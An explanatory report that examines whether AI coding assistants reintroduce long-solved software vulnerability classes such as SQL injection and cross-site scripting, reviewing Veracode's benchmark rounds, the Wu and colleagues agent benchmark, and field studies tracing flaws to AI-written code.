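# Does AI coding assistance bring back software vulnerabilities that had largely been solved?

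## What does it mean for a vulnerability class to be solved?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended, such as read other customers' records or take control of the machine. Few of these mistakes are new. A small number of kinds recur in product after product, and programmers have had a simple way to prevent several of them for about twenty years. AI coding assistants now write a growing share of new code. They range from tools that complete the line a developer is typing to coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them and run commands over many steps. The models behind these assistants learned from existing code, including its mistakes, so one worry is that they will repeat them. To assess that risk, we need to know which mistakes had gone away, and in what sense.

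A vulnerability class, such as SQL injection, is a kind of flaw with one underlying cause. Two public registers track vulnerabilities, and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has a central part in both. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each individual flaw found in a particular product, while Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers each kind of mistake. SQL injection is CWE-89, for example, but a SQL injection hole in one firm's billing software would have its own CVE number. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces CWE back to an exercise that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types; the first public draft appeared in March 2006. The current edition, MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, has 956 entries for software and hardware.

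### SQL injection in a few lines

SQL is the language in which most programs query databases. Suppose a website looks up a user by the name that a visitor types into a form:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

If the visitor types `alice`, the database looks for Alice. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the joined text becomes a different command:

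```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The visitor's quotation mark closes the name early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the query. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every user. Other inputs can change or delete records.

The cure is a parameterised query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The safe code is no longer than the vulnerable code. Its question mark is a placeholder for the name, which the program sends to the database separately from the command. The database therefore treats whatever the visitor types as a name, so the attack above only searches for a user called `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

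The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an alert about SQL injection after attackers used it in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. The alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), dates the remedy in MySQL, a widely used database, to 2004. The agencies also warn against the older practice of "sanitising" input by filtering out suspicious characters, because attackers often get round the filters and large companies struggle to enforce them everywhere.

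### How developers pushed back the other classes

Cross-site scripting is much the same confusion of data with commands, but in the web browser. If a visitor posts a comment containing a script and the site prints it unchanged, the script runs in the browser of everyone who reads the page. Sites prevent this by escaping the text, which means writing `<` as `&lt;` so that the browser displays the character instead of treating it as the start of an instruction. For years developers had to remember to do this everywhere a page printed something. Then web frameworks, the ready-made code on which most sites are built, began escaping text automatically. Django's templates have done so by default since 2008. React also escapes by default, and a developer who wants raw HTML has to use a property named `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Some gaps remain, such as links that contain script.

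Buffer overflows needed a bigger change, to different programming languages. In C and C++, a program that copies 200 characters into a space meant for 100 can overwrite adjacent memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters can sometimes take over the program. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* describes these defects as prevalent and regularly used to compromise systems. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting the faulty program before it runs or by stopping it when it attempts the bad write. CISA (2025) encouraged government, universities and industry to adopt these languages.

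Google's Android has the best field figures. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, against an industry norm of about 70%. The number of memory vulnerabilities dropped from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Google achieved this mostly by changing the language of new code, and by 2025 its developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the platform. Vander Stoep estimates roughly 1,000 memory flaws per million lines of C and C++ and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is uncertain because it rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release, and because people have had far longer to search the old C++. Still, if the true Rust figure were ten times higher, the gap would be a factor of 500. Some risk remains with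 Rust because about 4% of Android's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks.

Cryptographic vulnerabilities came mostly from choices left to programmers, who invented their own ciphers, protected passwords with outdated algorithms such as MD5, or left encryption keys in the source code. Newer libraries make most of those choices for them. PHP's `password_hash` function picks a suitable algorithm, and Python's `cryptography` package offers ready-made recipes and keeps the low-level parts in a module named `hazmat`, for hazardous materials. But programmers can still compute an MD5 hash with one line of standard Python.

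### Three senses of "solved"

People who call a vulnerability class solved may mean that developers know a fix, that their tools apply the fix by default, or that the flaw is rare in the software people run. A known fix helps only developers who apply it, while a default fix protects even those who have never heard of the problem, as long as they use the tool in the ordinary way. A flaw can stay common long after its fix becomes the default, because old code stays in use and nobody has to adopt the new tools.

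The gap between knowing a fix and being rid of the flaw was already an embarrassment two decades ago. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, drew on MITRE's work with over 25,000 CVE entries to describe flaws that should never appear in carefully built software. He used five criteria:

- many developers have made the same mistake before;
- books and articles explain it;
- it is obvious to anyone who thinks about attacks;
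- the simplest standard attack works;
- a tester could find it within five minutes.

A flaw is unforgivable if it meets the criteria on precedent and documentation and at least two of the others. His list of thirteen candidates includes buffer overflows triggered by a long string of the letter A, cross-site scripting with an ordinary script tag, SQL injection with a single quotation mark, and "grow-your-own crypto".

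Most of these classes are still around. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Memory errors take six of the 25 places, with out-of-bounds writes the highest at fifth. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws belong to classes that have made the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA also found that three of today's ten most common classes would have counted as unforgivable by the 2007 standard. The agency blames organisational culture more than technical difficulty. That seems fair for SQL injection but less so for memory errors, because removing them from an old product can mean rewriting a large body of C or C++ over several years.

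The ranking needs careful reading, because it measures how many flaws people report and how severe they are. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula. For each class,

score = 100 × F × S, with F = (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min),

where n is the number of CVE records that trace back to the class, n_min and n_max are the smallest and largest such numbers for any class, and S is the average severity on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale. The data are 39,080 records from June 2024 to June 2025. Nothing in the formula stands for the amount of code that people wrote. Cross-site scripting could therefore top the list because the world produces an enormous quantity of web pages, even if the flaw has become much rarer per page. The list does show that these flaws are numerous. It cannot show that developers make the mistake as often as they used to.

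When asking whether AI brings old flaws back, it is most useful to call a vulnerability class solved if it has a known, easy and general fix that current tools or frameworks apply by default, even if old code still contains the flaw. The definition doesn't also require the flaw to be rare, because that would exclude SQL injection, the textbook case. A known fix alone isn't enough, since ordinary developers have never stopped introducing some flaws that have one.

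| Class | Known, cheap, general fix? | Default in current tools? | Rare in practice? | Solved class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | Yes, parameterised queries | Yes in frameworks that build the queries; no in hand-written SQL | No, 2nd in the 2025 Top 25 | Yes |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Yes, escaping | Yes in the main web frameworks | No, 1st | Yes |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327 and relatives) | Yes, vetted libraries | Mostly, in newer libraries | Unclear, absent from the Top 25 | Yes, with less confidence |
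| Memory errors (CWE-787 and relatives) | Yes for new code, memory-safe languages | Yes in Rust, Java or Python; no in C and C++ | No overall, though falling in Android | Only outside C and C++ |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | Yes, encoding line breaks | No, in most logging tools | Unclear, absent from the Top 25 | No |
| Missing authorisation (CWE-862) | No | No | No, 4th, up five places | No |

Several of these verdicts depend on the setting. A developer who uses Django's own database layer gets parameterised queries automatically, but one who writes raw SQL can still join strings, and the database will run the result. Memory errors are solved in some languages but not in C, so an AI that writes an overflow in C is making a mistake that C programmers still make. If it chose C for a job where a human would have picked Rust, that choice would be the step backwards. The verdict on weak cryptography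 is the least certain. Its absence from the Top 25 may mean that developers now avoid it, or only that it produces fewer public reports than flaws an outsider can probe from a browser.

Log injection lets an attacker add false entries to a program's log. Suppose a program writes "failed login for" and then the name a visitor typed. A visitor who types a line break followed by an invented entry can record an event that never happened, and an investigator may later believe it. Encoding the line break prevents this and takes almost no effort, but most logging tools write out whatever text they receive, so the program is vulnerable unless the developer adds protection.

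Missing authorisation does not even have a general fix. A customer opens invoice 1042, changes the number in the address to 1043, and sees a stranger's invoice because the program never checks whether the customer is allowed to see it. Frameworks make the check easy to write, but the rule itself (which customers, which invoices, which staff may override) depends on the business, and somebody has to think of it. Christey's list of unforgivable flaws includes one of this kind, opening an administrator's page by typing its address. A single lapse can therefore be inexcusable even when tools have no default fix for its class. If AI models do badly on log injection or authorisation, that is a security problem, but it is not evidence that a solved class has come back.

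### What would show a return

Reintroduction means that using AI makes a solved class of vulnerability more common than in the code developers would otherwise have written. Showing this requires measuring how often a solved class occurs, comparing that rate with human code for similar work, and establishing that AI caused the increase.

The rate might be flaws per program, per task or per thousand lines. It has to cover one class at a time, since unsolved classes can dominate a combined total. Researchers measure such rates mainly through static analysis and exploit tests. Static analysis searches code for flaws without running it, for example by tracing whether text from a form can reach a query through string joining. It is practical to run on millions of lines, but it raises false alarms and misses real flaws. An exploit test attacks the running program and records whether the attack works.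 For the website above, the tester would submit `' OR '1'='1` and see whether the whole user table came back. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but a failed test rules out only the attacks that the tester tried.

A vulnerability rate for AI code means little without the rate for people doing similar work in the same language and framework, which is plainly not zero. The age of the software also matters. Christey observed that products tend to start with obvious flaws in their most important functions, then get hasty partial fixes, and only later a systematic clean-up that removes the common types of flaw. A month-old application written by an AI will look bad next to a ten-year-old one written by people, but a month-old application written by a person might look bad too.

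Even a fair comparison may not show whether AI assistance caused a flaw. People who rely heavily on AI may be less experienced or more rushed, and might have written the same flaw without it. Randomly assigning the assistant to some developers avoids this problem. Tracing a flawed line to the assistant shows where the flaw came from, but not what a human would have written instead.

National statistics cannot replace this work. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports one-year increases of more than 3,000 records for cross-site scripting and almost 1,000 for SQL injection, in a period when AI assistants were spreading fast. But the total number of CVE records also grew, and the organisations that publish them supplied a CWE label for 67% of records, up from 53% a year earlier. Records are also dated from a flaw's publication, which may come many years after a developer wrote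 it.

Volume also matters, because the number of flaws is the flaw rate multiplied by the amount of code. Suppose a team builds 100 database pages a year, two of them open to SQL injection. With an AI assistant, it builds 300. At the same flaw rate, it would release six vulnerable pages a year, and even if the assistant halved the rate, it would release three.

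## How often do AI models write the old flaws in tests?

In 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of code as a developer types. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested the security of its suggestions in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a partly written program that Copilot could complete safely or unsafely. Most were based on MITRE's Top 25 list of software weaknesses. Copilot produced 1,689 programs, which the researchers checked mostly with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, and otherwise by hand. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable.

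People still quote that figure, although the model behind the 2021 Copilot went out of use long ago. The figure comes from situations the researchers deliberately picked because a programmer might slip in them, so it doesn't estimate how much of Copilot's code is vulnerable. Most code offers no opportunity for, say, SQL injection. Later tests also measure how often a model writes a particular flaw when the task makes that flaw possible.

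### Veracode's 80 tasks

Veracode, an American company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, first ran one such test in July 2025 on over 100 models and has repeated it since. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the full method. The researchers wrote 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four vulnerability classes (SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection).

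Each task is a single function with a gap in it and a comment describing what the missing code should do. In one Python task, the function opens a database, and the comment asks for every column from the `users` table where the `id` matches the one provided. The model can write a parameterised query or build the query by joining strings, and either will find the right user. The tasks are security-neutral, meaning the prompt doesn't mention security, because Veracode wants to know what a model writes for a developer who isn't thinking about it. Veracode then compiles the answer, if the language requires that, and runs its own static analysis tool to look for the flaw that the task tests for. The security pass rate is the share of tasks in which the tool finds no flaw.

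The average security pass rate was 55% in the first round. It was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in July 2026, even though by then nearly all the code compiled. On 29 October Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%.

The rates by class for July 2026 come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October rates come from Vonk's blog post on the new results, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

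| Round | Overall average | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% |

In the October figures, models wrote weak cryptography in about one task in eight and SQL injection in about one in six. They left cross-site scripting holes in more than four tasks out of five. The log injection results are even worse, but log injection isn't a solved class of flaw, so including it worsens the overall average without showing whether solved flaws are returning.

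Some of the cross-site scripting failures are excusable, because Veracode's tasks show the model a single function and, as Veracode acknowledges, the model cannot tell from it which variables hold untrusted data. A program should escape a variable that holds a stranger's comment, but not one that holds HTML prepared by the site's own code. Database queries don't require this distinction, since a parameterised query is safe whatever the input and a model can always use one. The missing context doesn't excuse all the cross-site scripting failures, however, because web frameworks also lack this information and escape by default.

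Java scored lowest in every round, with 28.5% in 2025 and 31% in October 2026, when the other three languages scored between 57% and 64%. Veracode suspects that the cause is old Java code in the training data.

### What the October rise is worth

Veracode sells the kind of scanner it uses to test the code, and its reports recommend buying one. It therefore has a reason to stress how much AI code fails, although here it was reporting an improvement. A bigger problem is that the published numbers are inconsistent.

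Every class has the same number of tasks, so the average of the four class rates should be close to the overall average. Vonk found that the October class rates average 50.4% and the language rates 52.9%, while the scores of the 18 individual models do average 62%. The mismatch dates back to the first round, when the class rates averaged 48%, against a reported 55%. In July 2026 they averaged 49%, against a reported 56%.

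One likely explanation is that the overall average covers only the newest models, while the breakdowns pool all the models Veracode has tested since the series began. The July figures in Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) support this. Large, medium and small models average 53%, 51% and 51%, all below the overall 56%. That could not happen if the overall average covered the same models as the three size groups and counted each model equally.

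If the breakdowns do pool old and new models, the newest models are better than the class rates suggest. Veracode had tested over 150 models by the spring. Suppose the 18 models in the October round joined a pool of 150 and raised its cross-site scripting rate from 15% to 18%. Their own rate would have to be about

15 + 3 × (168 / 18) = 43%.

The same calculation gives roughly 91% for weak cryptography, 90% for SQL injection and 18% for log injection. These four rates average about 60%, close to the 62% that Veracode reported. The reconstruction is rough because the July rates are rounded to whole numbers, and an error of half a point in one of them shifts the result by about four points. Veracode has not published the weighting needed to check it. But the reconstruction would explain how the overall average rose six points while three of the four class rates barely moved.

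The set of models also grew from 11 in July to 18 in October, so stronger additions may account for part of the rise. Comparing successive models from one company avoids this problem. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025. Its successor Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026), and Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October. OpenAI's models started higher and gained much less. GPT-5 scored 70% in October 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 68% in July 2026, and GPT-6-Sol scored 73%.

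Veracode called the 73% a record that broke a "previous high of 68%". But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported a then-record 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The new record is therefore one point higher, a difference of about one task, since each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points.

The margin of error is far larger than that. If a model attempts 80 tasks once each and passes 73% of them, the usual 95% margin is

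1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 80) ≈ 0.097,

or about 10 points either way. This assumes that the October round kept the 80 tasks of earlier rounds, and it treats them as a random sample of similar tasks. The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 83%, so the test can't separate Opus 5.5 from GPT-5 Mini. The margin on a difference between two models is wider still, at about 15 points, but the 24-point rise from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5 exceeds it. Anthropic's models do seem to have improved at these tasks. The evidence that the best available model has improved since October 2025 is very weak.

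Veracode's test has two gaps that weighting the results differently wouldn't fix. It doesn't check whether the code works, so a model could pass a SQL task by writing code that never runs a query, although a manual check of a small sample found this to be extremely rare. Also, no human programmers attempted the 80 tasks, so the results don't show whether a 16% rate of SQL injection is better or worse than an ordinary developer's.

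### Larger programs under attack

Filling a gap of a few lines is also a poor match for how people use AI in late 2026, when a coding agent may write whole files or applications. Veracode tests raw models, without the tools that let an agent run and revise its work (*LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer*, 2026). Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents more recently in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They gave six agents 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, then attacked the programs the agents wrote.

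The researchers, at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, started from 150 vulnerabilities. Public CVEs in open-source projects account for 115, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability became three tasks of different scope. In the smallest, the agent rewrites the functions that contained the flaw, an average of 155 lines. In the middle one, it rewrites the affected files, and in the largest, it rebuilds a substantial part of the project, an average of 4,120 lines. The tasks cover seven languages and 24 vulnerability classes.

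The agent receives a description of what the code should do, which doesn't mention security. It can read the rest of the project, build the program and write its own tests, but it has no internet access. When it finishes, two hidden sets of tests run. Functional tests check that the program does its job, and exploit tests try the original attack and variations on it. The main result is the joint pass rate, the share of tasks in which the program passes both sets. Both are required because an empty program has no flaws such as SQL injection and would score well on security alone.

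| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

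Five of the six models produced working code on roughly nine tasks out of ten, but most of that code was vulnerable to the attack. A developer who only checked that the program worked would not have noticed the flaw. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol is two tasks out of 450, which is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic's safety filter also rejected some of Fable 5's attempts, so its score may slightly understate its ability.

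The last column of the table counts only the vulnerabilities that a model avoided in all three tasks. Even Fable 5 did so for 18 of the 150. A model that writes a function safely may well write it unsafely when it has to produce the whole file.

Larger tasks did not consistently make the models' code less secure. In Wu and colleagues' detailed figures, the joint pass rate rose for three models and fell for three between the smallest and largest tasks, although they write that it stays level or rises with scope for every model. GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 20.0% to 30.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 22.7% to 16.0%. Much of DeepSeek's drop came from code that didn't work, and among the projects where its code worked at every scope, its security rate was slightly higher on the largest tasks. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the structure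 around it, while one building a whole module can choose a safer design.

### Local checks and unstated policies

The joint pass rate depends heavily on the type of vulnerability. Wu and colleagues sorted the 24 classes into eight families and pooled the results of all six models:

| Family | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
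| Injection, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation (loading stored data that can trigger code) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch what an attacker chooses) | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The researchers attribute this ranking to what the programmer has to know. Some defences are local checks that a careful programmer includes when writing the code. Others depend on a policy that nobody has stated, such as which files a visitor may read or which details a page should hide.

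The paper's example of a local check comes from libheif, a library for reading image files. Some of these images refer to other images, and the original code read the first reference without checking that there was one. A malformed file with an empty list of references could therefore make the program read memory that it shouldn't. Five of the six models wrote code that handled the empty list. In one of these successful attempts, the agent never discussed an attack in its recorded work. It just wrote a loop that stopped when there was nothing left to read. The sixth model, GPT-5.6-Sol, left the check out, and its program crashed on the malformed images.

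The paper's example of an unstated policy comes from LocalAI, an application for running AI models on one's own server. A user can give it an address to load a model from, including the address of a file on the server itself. The unstated policy is that the program should refuse any file outside its models folder. All six models wrote code that read whatever file the address named, so an attacker could fetch the server's list of user accounts. GPT-5.6-Sol had tested its version carefully, but only with files inside the permitted folder.

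According to this explanation, current agents write secure code mainly as a by-product of writing good code, and seldom account for how someone might abuse the program. This fits the top and bottom of the table well. It also means that many of the lowest scores have little to do with old, solved flaws, because access control and information exposure problems have no general fix.

### Why 25% is not a rate for ordinary code

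The benchmark includes only code in which human developers had already made a security mistake. Wu and colleagues kept a vulnerability only if the original code worked but failed the security test, so on these tasks the original human code scores 0% and the later human repair scores 100%. Neither score is a fair comparison for a model writing the code for the first time. A fair comparison would require other programmers to attempt the same tasks from the same descriptions, and the benchmark doesn't include such a group.

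The selection also favours difficult cases. For the public CVEs, the researchers preferred vulnerabilities whose fixes changed many files and lines in large projects. They then chose the final set to cover the most serious classes of vulnerability in each language. These choices suit a demanding test, but a developer asking for a simple web form should not expect three-quarters of the results to be vulnerable.

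Models may have seen a project's repaired code during training, or its vulnerable version, so familiarity with the projects could raise or lower the scores. Security experts who audited 120 failed attempts found cases in which models had reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw. The tasks also include no request for security, and adding one considerably raised the joint pass rate for three of the four models the researchers retested.

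Some of the researchers work for the team that makes Qwen, and Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models tested, helped write the tests and task descriptions. It finished third, so there is no obvious sign that this gave it an advantage.

Other benchmarks show a similar gap between working and secure code. In BaxBench, by Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), models build the server side of small web applications from scratch, in 392 tasks across six languages. The researchers then attack the running applications, and in the original results they could exploit around half of the working programs. In SusVibes, introduced by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, agents add features to existing Python projects at points where developers had once introduced a vulnerability. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for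 only 10.5%.

Those results are from models that are now well out of date. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on four newer models that Ilya Kabanov, an independent researcher, tested in July 2026 on 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave working answers to between 83% and 95% of the tasks, compared with between 44% and 61% for the earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw, so more than half of each model's working answers were vulnerable. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it had no part in designing the tests or drawing the conclusions.

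### Which solved classes still appear

The best figures for individual solved vulnerability classes come from Veracode's October round and the detailed results of Wu and colleagues. The table gives the share of code that was vulnerable, counting only code that worked in the case of Wu and colleagues.

| Class | Veracode's short tasks | Wu and colleagues' larger tasks | Vulnerabilities behind the larger tasks |
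|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 13% | Not tested | None |
| SQL injection | 16% | 76% | 8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 82% | 65% | 6 |
| Out-of-bounds writes | Not tested | 48% | 3 |

The out-of-bounds writes are all in C and C++, where they don't count as a solved class. The benchmark specifies the language in advance, so it doesn't test whether an AI would choose C where a human would choose Rust.

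Models avoid weak cryptography more often than the other largely solved flaws, though the only evidence for this here comes from Veracode's short tasks. If the rates for each type of flaw combine results from old and new models, the latest models may make this mistake in fewer than one task in ten.

AI models did badly on cross-site scripting in both tests. Missing context can't explain the second result, because Wu and colleagues let the agents read the surrounding project. But both tests focus on code where the framework's automatic escaping doesn't guarantee safety. In Veracode's tasks, the model has to handle the text itself, and in the larger tasks, the original developers had already introduced a vulnerability. Neither test measures how often a model asked for an ordinary React page would turn off the default protection.

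SQL injection has the widest gap between the two tests. The six models made 144 attempts at the larger tasks across its eight vulnerabilities. The code worked in 118 attempts, but 90 of those programs were open to injection. The joint pass rate was 19.4%, about the same as for access control. This is evidence against the idea that models do well whenever the defence is a local check, since a parameterised query is about as local as a defence can be.

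Part of the gap must come from the choice of tasks. Veracode's example is a textbook query with one value to fill in. In a mature project, an injection flaw is more likely to remain in code that is harder to protect, such as a feature that lets users choose which column to sort by. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so the programmer has to check the name against a list of permitted ones. The exploit tests are also stricter, because a program fails if any of several attacks succeeds. With only eight vulnerabilities, one unusually hard case can shift the result by more than ten points.

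When asked for a simple query, models write SQL injection about one time in six, and the newest models perhaps one time in ten. But in difficult parts of large projects where people had already made the mistake, about three-quarters of the working code that models produce is vulnerable.

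## Do the old flaws reach real software?

Flaws that models produce in tests may not cause harm in real projects. A reviewer may catch them, or the framework may make them harmless. Developers may also rarely ask for the kind of code the tests focus on. Field studies can show which flaws get through, but researchers first have to work out which code an AI wrote, and most software has no record of that.

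### Tracing published flaws back to AI tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) start from flaws that are already public. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a running count of published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. It relies on commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, each with a date, an author and a message. The researchers describe their method on the Vibe Security Radar website:

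1. They collect security advisories from public databases, including the CVE register.
2. They look for the commit that fixed each flaw.
3. They run `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from.
4. They search that earlier commit for the signature of any of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.
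5. A language model reads both commits and judges whether the earlier one really caused the flaw.

By 24 March 2026 they had found 78 AI-linked flaws among 46,831 advisories, 43 of them of high or critical severity. But they had a fix to trace for only 24% of the advisories, so the share should be worked out on those:

0.24 × 46,831 ≈ 11,240, and 78 / 11,240 ≈ 0.7%.

That percentage looks low given that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public GitHub commits in one month of early 2026, according to Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. But the two percentages cover different code. Flaws can be found years after they were written, so many of these advisories concern code from before AI agents were common.

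To illustrate, suppose a fifth of the traced flaws come from recent code, AI wrote a tenth of that code, and a third of AI commits carry a signature. If AI code is as flawed as human code, the researchers would find signatures on 0.2 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.7% of flaws. They would find almost the same share if AI code is twice as flawed but only a sixth of AI commits carry a signature. A share of about 0.7% is therefore compatible with AI code being safer than human code, equally safe or less safe.

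Some AI-written code certainly lacks a signature. Claude Code always leaves one, Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. He estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times higher, at 400 to 700. His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with over 300 advisories. Its developers rely heavily on vibe coding, meaning they describe what they want and accept the AI's code largely unread. They have removed most of the signatures, so Zhao's team could confirm only about 20 OpenClaw cases. Those cases still made up more than a quarter of the 74 the team had confirmed at the time, so one project has a large effect on the total.

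The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. More use of AI would produce that increase even if the flaw rate stayed constant.

Few of the flaws the researchers highlight belong to solved classes. Among the ten most recent entries on the site in March, the only one that did was a cross-site scripting hole that let an outsider steal all the secrets of an application called Anchorr. Five of the ten were in OpenClaw, and most of those involved authorisation or file paths. The examples in *Bad Vibes*, an April 2026 announcement from Georgia Tech, are command injection, authentication bypass and server-side request forgery.

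### Comments and coding style as evidence

Published flaws are a selective sample, because somebody has to find and report each one. An alternative is to collect AI-written code and search it for flaws. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for comments that credited an AI tool, with phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot", and collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They dropped 586 files in which the phrase wasn't in a comment and checked the remaining 7,117 with CodeQL. It reported at least one finding that matched a CWE class in 861 of them (12.1%).

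This failure rate is far lower than in the laboratory tests, but most ordinary files contain no code where the flaws targeted by those tests could occur. Some of the findings, such as failing to close a file after use, are hardly security flaws. The scan found 77 classes of flaw, including SQL injection. Schreiber and Tippe did not scan comparable human-written files, so we can't tell whether 12% is high.

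The comments are weak evidence of authorship too. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines, so a person could easily have written the faulty part. They acknowledge that developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also be less experienced than most. They ran their searches in February 2024, so the results cover models that are long out of use.

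Most AI code carries no such comment, so Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to recognise it by style. They built a detector from five existing tools for spotting AI-written text and applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, from 2022 to mid-2025, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

To choose and test the combination, they needed code that people had certainly written, so they compared about 40,000 files from 2008 to 2010 with the same number of files they had asked AI models to write. But programming has changed a great deal since 2010, so a detector could do well on this test partly by telling old code from new.

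Even on this test, the detector was right only 72% of the time. It caught 72.2% of the AI files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI really were. Since the two groups were the same size, the share of human files that it wrongly labelled as AI must have been

0.722 × (1 − 0.716) / 0.716 ≈ 29%.

In the real projects, the share of files the detector labelled as AI-written ranged from 25% in Java to 45% in TypeScript. At this error rate, it would label about 29% of files as AI-written even if people had written all of them. It also estimated AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

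The vulnerability results have the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the introduced flaws to people and so less than 25% to AI, which is again below the detector's error rate. AI's share is higher in some classes, including CWE-916 (weak password hashing), where the detector attributed 43.1% of cases to AI. That class is closely related to weak cryptography, so this is the closest the paper comes to showing a solved flaw returning. But when many classes are compared, the highest rates will often be due to chance, and a detector tested on code from 2010 may be more likely to misclassify modern web code as AI output.

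Wang and colleagues also write that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects. That would be a direct sign of a model spreading an old flaw, but they don't say how many templates they found. They also contradict themselves about AI's net effect. By their own measure, AI accounts for a larger share of introduced flaws than of fixes in every language, with a gap ranging from 0.4 points for Rust to 7.6 for C#. Yet they call the effect "relatively positive" in one passage and negative in another, and when discussing trends over time they put AI's fixes ahead of the flaws it introduces.

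### Inside 200 vibe-coded applications

Authorship is much easier to establish when an AI wrote nearly all of the code. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that creates applications from a description. They required an AI to have made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and to have written at least 90% of the lines. They then randomly sampled 200 web applications that were live on the internet.

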